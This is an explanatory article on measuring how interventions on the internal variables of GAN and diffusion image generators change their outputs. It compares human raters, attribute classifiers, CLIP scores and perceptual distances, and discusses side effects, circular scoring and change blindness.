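# How the effects of latent interventions on generated outputs are measured

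## Interventions, output pairs and readouts

An image generator turns random numbers into a picture by computing many thousands of internal variables. To find out what one of these variables represents, researchers often change it, generate the picture again from the same random numbers, and compare the two pictures. If the face has glasses only in the second picture, the variable presumably has something to do with glasses. A person, a classifier or a distance formula can make the comparison, and they can give quite different results for the same two pictures.

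Researchers intervene because observation alone does not show what causes an output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, found parts of a generator whose activity tracks the trees or sofas in its pictures, but noted that these parts need not cause the objects to appear. Forcing a part off and checking whether the object disappears tests directly whether the part causes it.

### Generators, latents and directions

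Many of the methods began with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network, the generator, is trained to produce images, while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Interventions involve only the generator. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) treats the generator as a deterministic function g that maps a code z to an image x = g(z), so the same code always gives the same face. The code is a list of random numbers (512 in this paper).

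Such a code is the simplest example of a latent, which is any internal variable of a generator. A direction is a vector n in the space of codes. Moving a code z along n means replacing z with z + αn, where the size of α sets how far the code moves and its sign sets which way.

Units sit deeper inside. A generator computes in layers, and Bau and colleagues split it at one of them, so that r = h(z) and x = f(r). The intermediate result r is a stack of small two-dimensional maps, 512 of them in one layer they examine, and each map is a unit. They switch a unit off by setting its map to zero and on by setting it to a fixed value, leave the other units alone, and let the remaining layers finish the picture. (To put a number on the causal effect, they use a segmentation model, which labels every pixel with an object class.)

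Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it gradually, which takes tens to hundreds of passes through the network where a GAN needs one, as Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision-centric generative AI models*. Since 2023, a transformer has replaced the older convolutional network in many of them. (Autoregressive generators, another family, build an image token by token.) A diffusion model runs the same layer at every step, so the layer produces a trajectory of activations, as Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) stress in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. A researcher who intervenes on that layer therefore has to choose at which steps to do so.

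The effect of intervening on a feature in a diffusion model depends on the steps and strength of the intervention, so a description of the effect is incomplete without them. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) intervened on a "cartoon" feature at different stages of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Early intervention rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon. Intervention in the middle stage produced the cartoon look without changing the layout, and late intervention altered only minor texture.

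The features in such experiments usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, learned 5,120 such vectors for each of four blocks of a diffusion model. Adding a vector to the activations at chosen places in the image turns its feature on there, and subtracting it turns the feature off.

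### One intervention, step by step

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. Suppose researchers have found a direction n in a face generator and claim that it adds eyeglasses. Suppose too that moving along n does put eyeglasses on nearly every face, but also makes the face look about three years older and the background colour slightly warmer. The eyeglasses are the target effect, and the ageing and the warmer background are side effects.

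An edit meant to add eyeglasses can also make a face look older. When Shen and colleagues moved a GAN's latent codes along an eyeglasses direction and had a classifier score the faces again, the age score rose markedly, but moving the codes along the age direction barely changed the eyeglasses score. Older people, especially men, wear glasses more often in the generator's training photographs.

To measure the effect of the invented direction, the researchers first fix the seed, the number that determines all the computer's random choices. They generate a face x, then add αn to the latent, keep everything else the same, and generate a second face x'. The two images form an output pair. The researchers then apply a readout, which is the person, model or formula that measures the difference between the two images. They repeat the procedure for many seeds.

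For a GAN, fixing the seed fixes z, which is normally enough. For a diffusion model, the sampler also matters. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) add offsets to the activations of the network's innermost layer at each denoising step. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the offsets together determine the image. But many samplers add fresh noise at every step, and that noise also has to be the same in both runs. Otherwise x' will differ from x for reasons unrelated to n.

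Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a page in the manual of a widely used diffusion library, warns that a random number generator changes state with use, so passing the same generator to a second run gives different noise. It also warns that even an identical seed does not guarantee identical output. A quick precaution is to generate x twice with no intervention and apply the readout to both images. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes a related check for models that edit existing images. A null intervention, which sets an attribute to the value it already has, should leave the image unchanged, and the average pixel error and a perceptual distance measure any change.

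### Two formulas for the effect

Some readouts score one image at a time. A classifier, for instance, can return the probability m(x) that a face wears eyeglasses. The average effect of the intervention is then

E[m(x') − m(x)],

where E stands for the average over seeds. If the eyeglasses probability averages 0.04 before the intervention and 0.91 after it, the effect is +0.87. The number has a sign, so one can tell a direction that adds eyeglasses from one that removes them. It also belongs to a named attribute, because someone chose m to score eyeglasses.

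Other readouts take both images at once and return a distance d between them, with average effect

E[d(x, x')].

A distance is zero for identical images and positive otherwise. In the invented example, an average distance of 0.15 would indicate only how much the images changed. Adding eyeglasses, removing them or repainting the wall could each produce that distance.

Score differences can also cancel out when averaged, whereas distances cannot. If a direction makes half of all faces five years older and the other half five years younger, the average change in estimated age is zero even though the latent affects age, but the average distance is clearly positive. Random disturbances likewise tend to cancel in the average score difference and can only add to the average distance.

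Pairing also plays a different role in the two measures. The average of m(x') − m(x) equals the average of m(x') minus the average of m(x), so in principle one could estimate it from two unrelated sets of faces, but pairing makes the estimate more precise. Suppose estimated ages have a standard deviation of 12 years across faces, and the changes within pairs have a standard deviation of 2 years. With 100 images on each side, the standard error of the three-year ageing is about 1.7 years for unrelated faces and 0.2 years for pairs. The distance requires pairing, because two unrelated faces are far apart even without an intervention.

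People and vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, fit either formula because they can rate each image separately or look at both and describe the difference. Somebody must turn the descriptions into categories or scores before averaging.

### Why the effect depends on the readout

Both formulas contain the readout, so "the effect of the latent" is always its effect on some m or some d. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about three million numbers. The intervention may change most of them, and the readout reduces that change to one score or a short list of scores. Two readouts that capture different parts of the change will give different effects for the same latent, and both may be correct.

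Haas and colleagues scored their edits with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Their eyeglasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.32 and the age score by 0.68. This is decent evidence that the direction also affects apparent age, but poor evidence about which change is larger, because the two scores do not share a scale. The age score compares "an old person" with "a young person", which are opposites. The glasses score compares "a person wearing glasses" with "a person", and the second text also fits a face with glasses. Another reason for caution is that four of the five directions raised the gender score by exactly 0.66, which looks more like a score reaching its upper limit than four equally strong effects on gender.

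Even with a single classifier, researchers must choose a scale for measuring the effect. *CASL* (2026) uses logits, the unbounded scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and from 0.95 to 0.99 are equal in probability, but the second is about ten times as large in logits.

A readout can also rank interventions differently from a person looking at the images. *FreeSliders* (2025) compares pairs of "sliders", which are controls meant to change age, glasses or clutter in a room gradually. The slider with the larger change in CLIP score sometimes looked worse, because its images stayed nearly the same over much of the range or changed abruptly. The score doesn't capture this because it measures how well each image matches the text.

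### Did anything change, what changed, and did only that change?

Researchers put three different questions to an output pair, and a good answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

The easiest question to answer is whether the intervention changed the output at all. A distance between the outputs with and without the intervention is enough to show this, provided it exceeds the distance between two runs without an intervention. But almost any sufficiently large intervention changes the image, so a change means little without a control intervention of equal size. Haas and colleagues compared their directions with random ones of the same length. The random directions caused only minor changes at that length and quickly degraded the image at greater lengths.

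Identifying what changed requires a readout that can name what the outputs show. A classifier or segmentation model can only return attributes or object classes from a fixed list. Free description isn't limited to a list, but it can be wrong in more ways. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) tests how well vision-language models identify changes by having them pick the actual difference between two images from among plausible false ones.

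It is much harder to measure whether only the claimed thing changed, because that requires checking everything else in the picture. The usual approach is to pair a score for the target with a distance for the rest. Surkov and colleagues plot the CLIP similarity between the changed image and a text describing the intended edit against the LPIPS distance between the changed image and the original. LPIPS is a perceptual distance computed from the internal features of a trained vision network. But a distance over the whole image also counts the intended change, so adding eyeglasses raises it even if nothing else changes, and it is lowest when the intervention has no effect at all.

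Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, get around this by measuring effects inside and outside a region separately. In one case, they try to turn a dress red by adding one feature direction within the outline of the dress at every denoising step, leaving the prompt, starting noise and sampling settings unchanged. One readout scores how well the dress matches the words "red dress", and LPIPS measures the change everywhere else. Doubling the strength of the intervention did not improve the match but nearly doubled the change outside the dress, which the target score alone would not have shown.

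Methods with similar average effects on the target can also differ widely in how much they change the rest of the image. Xu and colleagues compared two reference methods on one generator over 1,000 editing cases. Rewriting the prompt raised the target score by 0.038 on average, and adding a direction computed from the activations of the desired image raised it by 0.039. The average change outside the target region was 0.39 for the rewritten prompt and 0.15 for the direction.

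A distance measured only outside a region misses changes inside it. In the invented example, if a researcher draws the region around the whole face, the distance includes the warmer background but not the ageing. A tighter outline around the glasses would include both changes in the distance, but the distance would not distinguish between them.

Given the same pairs from the invented direction, the five kinds of readout would report roughly the following:

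- A person would notice the eyeglasses at once, might notice the ageing if asked about the face, and would quite possibly overlook the background.
- An attribute classifier with eyeglasses and age on its list would show a rise in both scores and nothing about the background colour.
- A segmentation model would show new pixels of the class "eyeglasses", if it has that class, while older skin would still count as skin and a warmer wall as wall.
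- A perceptual distance would give one positive number for all three changes together.
- A vision-language model would probably write that the person now wears glasses, and whether it added the age or the background would depend partly on the question.

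## People looking at the images

Papers on latent interventions often report a "human evaluation", but the term covers four different practices. Researchers may look through their own images and caption the ones they publish. They may also ask strangers to describe a change in their own words, have raters score attributes listed on a form, or give participants a forced choice between two or more images. These practices differ mainly in whether viewers can report something the researchers did not expect.

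Researchers also use human judgments to check other measurements. For example, they compare people's labels for a GAN's units with a segmentation model's labels, or use human scores to correct a classifier. *CASL* includes a user study on whether its automatic editing score agrees with human perception.

### Authors choosing and captioning examples

The most common evidence for what a latent does is a row of before-and-after images with a caption that names the change. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) rely mostly on such figures in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They listed concepts in advance, such as "blond hair" or "holding a gun", and trained a sparse autoencoder that gives each concept its own block of numbers. Changing a block alters the prompt embedding, the form in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 receives its text prompt.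 In one figure, a brown-haired girl on horseback becomes blond. The team also looked through more than 50 images with swapped hair colour and found that the swap had worked in all of them.

El Harzli and colleagues do not describe how they picked the 50 images, and they knew what each one was supposed to show. With a random sample and a reliable judge, 50 successes out of 50 would be respectable evidence. A method that worked 94% of the time would produce such a run only about once in twenty attempts, so the true success rate would probably be higher than 94%. The researchers also mention that the interventions sometimes change other parts of the image, but they did not count how often, so the 100% success rate measures only the target effect.

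Showing only selected images can make a weak latent look strong. A latent that works for three seeds in ten yields about six good pairs from 20 seeds, enough for a figure. Researchers can also select which latents to show. GANSpace uses the main axes of variation in a GAN's internal features as directions. This method produces many directions, but the researchers labelled only a handful, and did so after looking at the images.

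Inspecting images is still a good way for authors to discover things. They can look for as long as they like, notice anything, and generate more images to follow up a hunch. But they can't easily confirm their own hunch this way, because they decide afterwards what counts as a success.

### Strangers describing a change freely

In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) wanted to catalogue what a generator can change without committing to a fixed vocabulary of attributes or objects, so they asked people who knew nothing about the latents to write down what they saw.

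The generator was BigGAN, trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. A random direction tends to change many things at once, which makes it hard to describe, so the team searched for directions with more limited effects. They started from a random vector d of length one and adjusted it to minimise

‖G_ℓ(z + d) − G_ℓ(z)‖²,

where G_ℓ(z) is what the first ℓ layers of the generator compute from the code z. The resulting "layer-selective" direction disturbs that layer as little as possible. The team also kept directions for different layers at right angles to one another, to get a variety of changes.

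The team used 20 directions for each of 64 random codes, or 1,280 in total. They applied each direction in cottage, kitchen, lake and medina (outdoor market) scenes, which gave 5,120 output pairs. For each pair, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, was paid six cents to view the two images side by side and describe the main changes in one or two sentences. One worker wrote that a street had become livelier, with more people and a bluer sky.

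Cleaning up the spelling and word forms left 2,800 distinct concepts. Workers used 1,372 of them more than once, and 122 appeared in all four kinds of scene. Among the concepts used more than 20 times, 48% were attributes such as "warmer", 32% were objects and 20% concerned geometry, such as the viewing angle. A list drawn up in advance would probably not have included "eerie" or "festive". But just over half of the concepts appeared only once, and a single use is weak evidence that the generator represents the concept named.

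The main collection has one description per pair, so it can't show whether two people would describe the same change similarly. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore collected ten descriptions for each of 600 layer-selective directions, 600 GANSpace directions and 600 random directions. All the directions had the same length and started from the same codes. The team measured agreement between annotators with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings.

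| Directions | Distinct words | Distinct two-word sequences | Shared wording (BLEU) | Shared meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,316 | 14,913 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| GANSpace | 2,975 | 18,622 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Layer-selective | 3,156 | 20,986 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

Annotators described the layer-selective directions with the richest vocabulary, agreeing least in wording and most in meaning. The team thinks people saw the same changes and described them in different words. That may be right, but the random directions scored higher than GANSpace on both measures of agreement and nearly as high as the layer-selective ones on meaning. The gaps are small, and the scores have no margins of error. Some of the agreement probably comes from the scenes, since two people describing an altered kitchen are likely to mention cabinets and light whatever the direction changed. Agreement between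 annotators therefore can't establish that a direction has one clear meaning.

To get from sentences to single concepts, the team assumed that each direction is roughly the sum of the directions for the words in its description. They solved

minimise over E: ‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖².

Each row of W records which words one description contains, the matching row of D is the direction described, and E holds one direction per word. The last term, with λ = 100, keeps the word directions from growing large to fit noise in the data. Each common word's direction draws on many descriptions, so one worker's odd choice of words has little influence. The team used forced choices to test separately whether the "tree" direction adds trees.

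Free descriptions can also be turned into a narrower score. In *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021), three workers looked at each of 342 output pairs, made with six directions, and each gave three words for the difference. A formula merged similar words, and the authors then decided which of the remaining words matched the label they were testing. The score is the share of matching words. If workers kept writing "older" about a glasses direction, the score would fall, but a reader could not tell why from the score alone.

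How many differences people mention depends heavily on what they are asked. In *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had three annotators examine each of 783 image edits that a model had made from written instructions. Although these edits are not latent interventions, the task of comparing two images is the same. Annotators answered questions about artifacts and unexpected changes as well as the main edit, and they listed six differences per edit on average. By majority vote, 85% of the edits reflected the instruction, but only 8% did so without anything unexpected, and 38% contained significant artifacts. Annotators began with a machine-written caption of the main difference, which they could accept or correct, so their descriptions of that difference were not fully independent of the caption.

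Free description is good for finding effects that nobody predicted, but it can't reliably show that an effect is absent. If a worker writes only "the person now wears glasses", the background may be unchanged, or its colour may have become warmer and the worker either missed the change or thought it too minor for a sentence about the main changes.

### Raters scoring named attributes

A rating form removes that ambiguity for the attributes it lists, because every rater must answer every question. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used ratings on a large scale in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They wanted to test gender classifiers on synthetic faces that differ in one attribute at a time, so they needed to know what each intervention did to the face.

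In one study, people rated 5,000 random faces generated with StyleGAN2, and the researchers used the ratings to find directions in the latent space. Moving along these directions produced 1,000 groups of eight matched faces, with each group covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these 8,000 faces too. Each of the 13,000 faces received five annotations for each of eight attributes: gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake the image looked. The 520,000 annotations took about ten hours to collect and cost 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total.

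Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided labels from a trained classifier, though these would have been cheaper and an earlier method had used them to find directions. They did so because a classifier learns correlations between attributes from its training data, and these correlations would carry over into the directions. If a classifier has learned to treat long hair as a sign of a woman, for example, a "gender" direction fitted to its labels will tend to lengthen hair, and the same classifier will then score the longer hair as a change of gender.

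A more basic reason to ask people is that a synthetic face has no true age or gender, only the ones viewers see in it. When the generator was meant to produce a woman and raters saw a man, the team took the raters' answer as correct. Raters mostly agreed with each other. For most attributes, their scores for the same image typically varied by about a tenth of the full scale, which is less than one step on the form. The lack of a true value is a reason to rely on people for perceived attributes, but it does not make them the best judges of whether a wall has become slightly warmer in colour.

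Human raters filling in a form are also limited to the attributes it lists, as two side effects in this study show. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard. Facial hair was on the form, so the team could measure the change and allow for it in the analysis. Making a dark-skinned man look like a woman tended to add earrings, which the team noticed only after collecting the annotations. Earrings weren't on the form, so none of the half a million answers recorded them.

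The team also removed images that raters found fake-looking or ambiguous, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. This makes sense for building a clean test set for classifiers, but an estimate of how reliably a direction works would have to include the removed images, because in some of them the direction failed.

Earlier researchers tested gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament and found the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the study's synthetic faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, age and facial hair mattered. The human raters do not explain this difference, which Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute to their study being experimental and the earlier work observational. Hair length, skin colour and gender are correlated in the photographs, so someone comparing groups can mistake an effect of hair for an effect of skin. In the experiment,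 the researchers varied the three separately.

In a successor study, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) used labels from trained models to find directions for race, gender, age and expression, then had nine people rate each image for each attribute being checked. This avoids circular scoring, in which the same instrument is used to find a latent and measure its effect. The team also painted everything outside the head white, partly because the background might sway the raters, but this meant the raters could not notice any side effects there.

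Some rating questions are too general to confirm much. For *LatentCLR* (2021), 100 people looked at generated images of birds changed along 32 directions and said whether there was an obvious change in content and whether it was "semantically meaningful". On average they answered "yes" to the first question for 17.4 directions, or 54%. The paper's summary figures of about 80% for the two questions seem to include every "maybe", since they match the share of directions that did not get a "no". The raters did not have to say what changed, so two people could both answer "yes" with different changes in mind. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), 16 assessors marked directions as interpretable or not, with two assessors for each direction. All had a background in computer vision, so they may have recognised typical latent directions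 more readily than other viewers.

### Forced choices between images

Two raters may use the same scale differently, so one may label "middle-aged" what the other labels "old". In a forced-choice task, raters work without a scale and pick which of several images best fits a word, or which of two shows more of an attribute.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested their word directions by showing participants a new image, a word such as "tree" and four altered versions of the image. One version moved the image along the direction for that word, and the other three moved it along directions for other words. Participants picked the correct version 66% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 76% for lakes and 60 to 64% for the other scenes. Participants did no better than guessing on only about 6% of the concepts. Among the most frequent concepts, they recognised attributes,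 mostly colours and lighting, 79% of the time, objects 64% and geometry 47%. Accuracy fell to 39% when the team learned a direction in one kind of scene and applied it in another.

This is better evidence than agreement between descriptions, because the images were new and the answer could have been wrong. But it shows only that "tree" fits this change better than it fits three other changes. A direction that adds trees and also darkens the sky can easily pass, and a participant who thinks none of the four images fits must still pick one. The result also depends on the alternatives, since it is easier to pick out "tree" among "red", "snow" and "wider" than among "leaf", "grass" and "green".

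In *Evaluating Perceptual Reliability of Latent Attribute Control in Diffusion-Based Fashion Generation*, Kuwahara, Kawanami and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attribute grows steadily along a latent path. They used a two-alternative forced choice, in which participants saw two images at a time and chose the one with more of the attribute. The images came from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only the clothing was altered. For each of four attributes (fit, lightness, glossiness and pattern scale), they made one latent with as little of the attribute as possible and one with as much as possible, then generated images at positions α along the path between them and slightly beyond. Of the 40 people they recruited, 37 gave complete responses.

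A Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a scale. It gives each image i a strength θ_i and assumes that

P(i is chosen over j) = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j)).

If two strengths differ by 1, people should choose the stronger image about 73% of the time. Kuwahara and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between α and the perceived strength θ, which is 1 if θ rises at every step and near 0 if there is no consistent order. The correlation was 0.67 for fit, 0.51 for pattern scale, 0.48 for glossiness and 0.31 for lightness. With a score based on CLIP, the image–text model, it was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all four.

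The CLIP scores follow the order of the images much more closely than the participants' judgments do, but the two measure different things. The participants judged glossiness by name. The CLIP score locates each image on a line between the CLIP representations of the two endpoint images from the same series, so images along the path will tend to fall in order even if what changes is not mainly glossiness. The near-perfect CLIP correlations therefore result partly from how the score is defined, and they don't show that glossiness changed.

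The low human correlations are also hard to interpret. Enlarging a pattern changed its density and contrast too, and if participants weighed these differently, these side effects would appear only as a weaker correlation. Kuwahara and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyze statistical power or model the effects of presentation order.

### What people overlook and what they imagine

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in a scene. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated an original scene with a modified one, separated by a brief blank. Observers had great difficulty identifying the changes, even when they were large and repeated many times. People often need ten seconds or more in this kind of task, according to *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*. In *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across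 Brief Interruptions*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark report that the effect occurs even when observers expect a change.

Without a blank between the two scenes, a change often "pops out" because the sudden local difference attracts attention, as *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* explains. Printed figures can't replace one image with the other in this way, so readers have to look back and forth between two images placed side by side. Scott-Brown, Baker and Orbach found in *Comparison blindness* that people can also miss changes when both images are visible at once.

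It is better to show an output pair by alternating the two images in the same place, with no blank gap between them. People can still miss changes that happen slowly, as when an animation moves a latent code smoothly along a direction, or in many places at once, as when colour shifts across the whole picture.

A colour change can be hard to spot even when it affects only one object. Le Moan and Pedersen (2019), in *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness*, showed 66 people cartoon scenes in which a single object switched colour, with a short blank between versions and a one-minute limit. The median change was about five times the smallest difference people can notice. Typical detection times fell into two groups, divided at about 36 seconds, and for some scenes quite a few people were very slow or never found the change. The participants knew that each pair contained exactly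 one difference, and workers paid six cents for two sentences are unlikely to spend half a minute searching a background.

People can also look directly at a change and not recognise it. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tracked the gaze of 59 people as they judged whether single images contained an AI edit, without seeing the originals. Each edit replaced an object with a plausible or implausible one. For example, a dog became a cat or a toaster. Larger edits drew more looking time overall, but whether people judged an image correctly depended mainly on plausibility. People more often looked at a replacement and still missed it when it was plausible.

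This matters for side effects because a generator trained on real photographs tends to change features in plausible combinations, such as adding glasses and making the face older. Deng's participants had no second image to compare, so the result may not fully apply to pairs of outputs, but it suggests that people would accept the ageing in the eyeglasses example without comment.

People sometimes react to faint changes they would struggle to name. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 participants judged single images as real or AI-edited. They identified 63.8% of the edited images when editing had left slight traces across the whole picture and 56.2% when the changes were confined to the edited region, so the traces elsewhere apparently helped. Viewers who sense that "something is different" can therefore be reacting to a small global shift, even if they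 attribute it to some object.

In the same study, participants also judged 28.4% of the real images to be edited. Psychologists have found the same tendency when people compare scenes. People readily see change in things that stayed the same, and *Differential Functioning of Retrieval/Comparison Processing in Detection of the Presence and Absence* describes how confirming that nothing has changed is much harder than detecting a change. A worker asked to describe how two images differ has even more reason to report a difference, even if there is none.

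A figure's caption directs the reader's attention, as a verbal cue does. In *To See or Not to See*, viewers found changes much faster when given such a cue, which shows that the changes had been visible all along. A reader told that a direction "adds eyeglasses" sees the eyeglasses at once and has little reason to look for anything else.

### Random samples, hidden labels and unchanged pairs

Researchers can avoid cherry-picking examples by choosing seeds at random before seeing any results and reporting the results for every seed. To support a claim about a method rather than a single latent, they also need to test a random sample of latents.

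Hiding labels helps keep captions and expectations from influencing raters. Raters should not know which latent produced a pair or what it supposedly does, and ideally not which image came first. Kuwahara and colleagues, for instance, randomised the order and left–right position of their images. However, raters without a cue may miss a change in the particular attribute being tested. One solution is to ask them for a free description first, then ask about several named attributes, including the claimed one.

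Using several raters reduces the influence of any one person, but which side effects are recorded depends heavily on how the raters' answers are combined. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of noticing the ageing in a pair of images. There is an 83% chance that at least one mentions it but only a 16% chance that three or more do, so a majority vote will usually discard it. Raters can also agree perfectly because they all missed the same change, such as the warmer background.

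Unchanged pairs, mixed in as catch trials, measure how often people see differences that aren't there. The human check in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) is a useful model, though the paper is about bias in automatic judges of image edits. Annotators decided whether visual cues, such as an inset, had altered the underlying edit. In one set of images, the researchers hid the identity of the cues and included sham controls. Annotators answered "yes" for the inset in 2 of 30 cases and for the sham in none, which is not a significant difference. When "slightly" was also counted, the difference was significant, at 11 of 30 against none. The researchers had chosen in advance to count only "yes", and they reported both results. A second annotator labelled 60 of the items and agreed on 98.3%. The blinding was only partial because the annotators knew the study's hypothesis.

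A careful study needs both unchanged pairs and control interventions because they measure different things. Suppose raters report ageing in 40% of pairs made with the eyeglasses direction, 25% of pairs made with random directions of equal length, and 10% of unchanged pairs. Roughly 10 percentage points come from raters imagining a change, and another 15 from the effect of any disturbance of that size. Only the remaining 15 points are evidence that the eyeglasses direction in particular makes faces look older.

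## Attribute classifiers as readouts

Few researchers can pay people to look at the images from every latent, seed and step size they try. An attribute classifier costs almost nothing per image, gives the same image the same score every time, and isn't affected by captions. But it repeats any mistake it learned from its training photographs, and averaging over more seeds won't remove a mistake it makes on every edited face.

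### Logits, probabilities and labels

Many face classifiers learn from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes/no labels each, such as "eyeglasses", "smiling" and "young". For each attribute, the network computes a logit l, which can be any number, and training pushes the logit up when the label is "yes" and down when it is "no". The formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

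converts the logit to a probability. A threshold, usually p > 0.5, then converts the probability to a yes/no label.

The same intervention can look strong or weak depending on which of these a researcher reports. Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the eyeglasses logit of three different faces:

| Face before the intervention | Logit | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly no glasses | −4 → −2 | 0.02 → 0.12 | no → no |
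| Doubtful | −0.5 → 1.5 | 0.38 → 0.82 | no → yes |
| Clearly glasses | 3 → 5 | 0.95 → 0.99 | yes → yes |

The average effect is +2 in logits and +0.19 in probability, and a third of the labels change. Because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, their average change depends heavily on the starting faces.

Labels can hide a small side effect almost completely. In the invented example, the eyeglasses direction makes every face look three years older. Suppose apparent ages average 38, with a standard deviation of 12 years. If the classifier separates "young" from "old" at 40, about 10% of the faces change label. If the threshold is 60, only about 2% do, although every face still looks three years older.

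Logits avoid both problems, but they can keep rising after the picture has stopped changing in any way that matters. A rise from 6 to 10 only takes the probability from 0.998 to 0.99995. In an average of logits, it counts as much as a rise from −2 to 2, which may be when the glasses appear. It therefore makes sense to report the average logit change together with the share of labels that changed.

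### From 500,000 scored faces to a direction

InterFaceGAN uses a classifier both to find latent directions and to measure their effects. Shen and colleagues trained one network on CelebA to predict smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The network also locates five facial landmarks, which they used to work out which way the head is turned. Before scoring each generated face, they shrank it from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, which probably removes some fine wrinkles.

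The team generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored them all. They needed this many partly because few people in the generator's training photographs wear glasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They discarded the rest because the predictor can be wrong about ambiguous faces, such as those of middle-aged people.

They then used 70% of the remaining codes to fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the codes of high-scoring faces from those of low-scoring ones. The direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary.

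For PGGAN, an early high-resolution face generator, each boundary agreed with the predictor on more than 95% of the held-out extreme faces and more than 75% of the other 480,000 faces. The predictor's labels were the only reference, since nobody labelled the generated faces by hand. The lower agreement on ordinary faces could mean that a flat boundary fits them poorly or that the predictor is unreliable on them. Shen and colleagues suggest the second explanation for similar results with StyleGAN, a later generator.

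To measure the effect of a direction, they moved the codes of 2,000 generated faces along it, scored all five attributes again and averaged the changes. They describe only one attribute predictor, so they apparently used the same network to find the directions and score the results. This circular scoring makes the target effects in particular less convincing.

### Reading the re-scoring table

In the resulting table, each row is a direction and each column is a score. The diagonal therefore contains the target effects, and the other cells contain side effects. These are the PGGAN results for two of the directions, where a positive change means older, more male or more likely to be wearing glasses:

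| Direction | Age score | Gender score | Eyeglasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| Eyeglasses | +0.19 | +0.37 | +0.24 |

The eyeglasses direction raised the gender score more than the eyeglasses score. This doesn't prove that the direction changes gender more than glasses, because the two scores may respond at different rates. Comparing numbers within a column is safer. In the gender column, for instance, the eyeglasses direction affected the score about as much as the age direction did.

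The table also puts numbers on the asymmetry between glasses and age, which is +0.19 one way and only +0.08 the other. Shen and colleagues treat this as information about how the attributes are entangled, but most of it could come from the scale of the scores. Their own linear model assumes that each score equals λ(n·z), where λ is the rate at which the score rises as the code moves along n. A step of length α along one direction then has these side effects:

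- Along the eyeglasses direction, the age score changes by α · λ_age · (n_age · n_glasses).
- Along the age direction, the eyeglasses score changes by α · λ_glasses · (n_age · n_glasses).

The overlap between the directions, n_age · n_glasses, is the same in both lines, so any asymmetry must come from the two values of λ. The diagonal of the table gives αλ, which is 0.50 for age and 0.24 for eyeglasses. Dividing each side effect by the diagonal entry in its column gives 0.19/0.50 = 0.38 and 0.08/0.24 = 0.33. If all the steps had the same length, the two directions overlap by about a third by either measure, and the asymmetry nearly disappears once we account for the eyeglasses score being harder to move.

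The asymmetry was also much weaker in another generator, StyleGAN. Moving its input codes along the eyeglasses direction raised the age score by 0.37, and moving them along the age direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.32.

An intervention can change an image without much change in its classifier scores. Shen and colleagues moved only the part of StyleGAN's latent code that feeds the last ten of its 18 layers, along each of five attribute directions. No direction raised its own target score by more than 0.04. They explain that these layers mainly control texture, such as skin colour and background, and that texture classifiers might reveal what the layers do. The five scores they used would not distinguish an image with a changed background from an unchanged one.

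### Older faces or a misled classifier

Rescaling explains the asymmetry but not why the age score rises when glasses appear. One possibility is that the generator ties the two attributes together because older men wear glasses more often in its training photographs. Moving a code towards glasses may also move it towards grey hair and wrinkles, so that the face really does look older.

The other possibility is that the classifier uses glasses as evidence of age. It was trained on the same kind of photographs, and counting frames as evidence can reduce its errors because they are easier to detect than fine wrinkles, especially in a shrunken image. Its age score would then rise even if the intervention added frames to the face and changed no other pixels.

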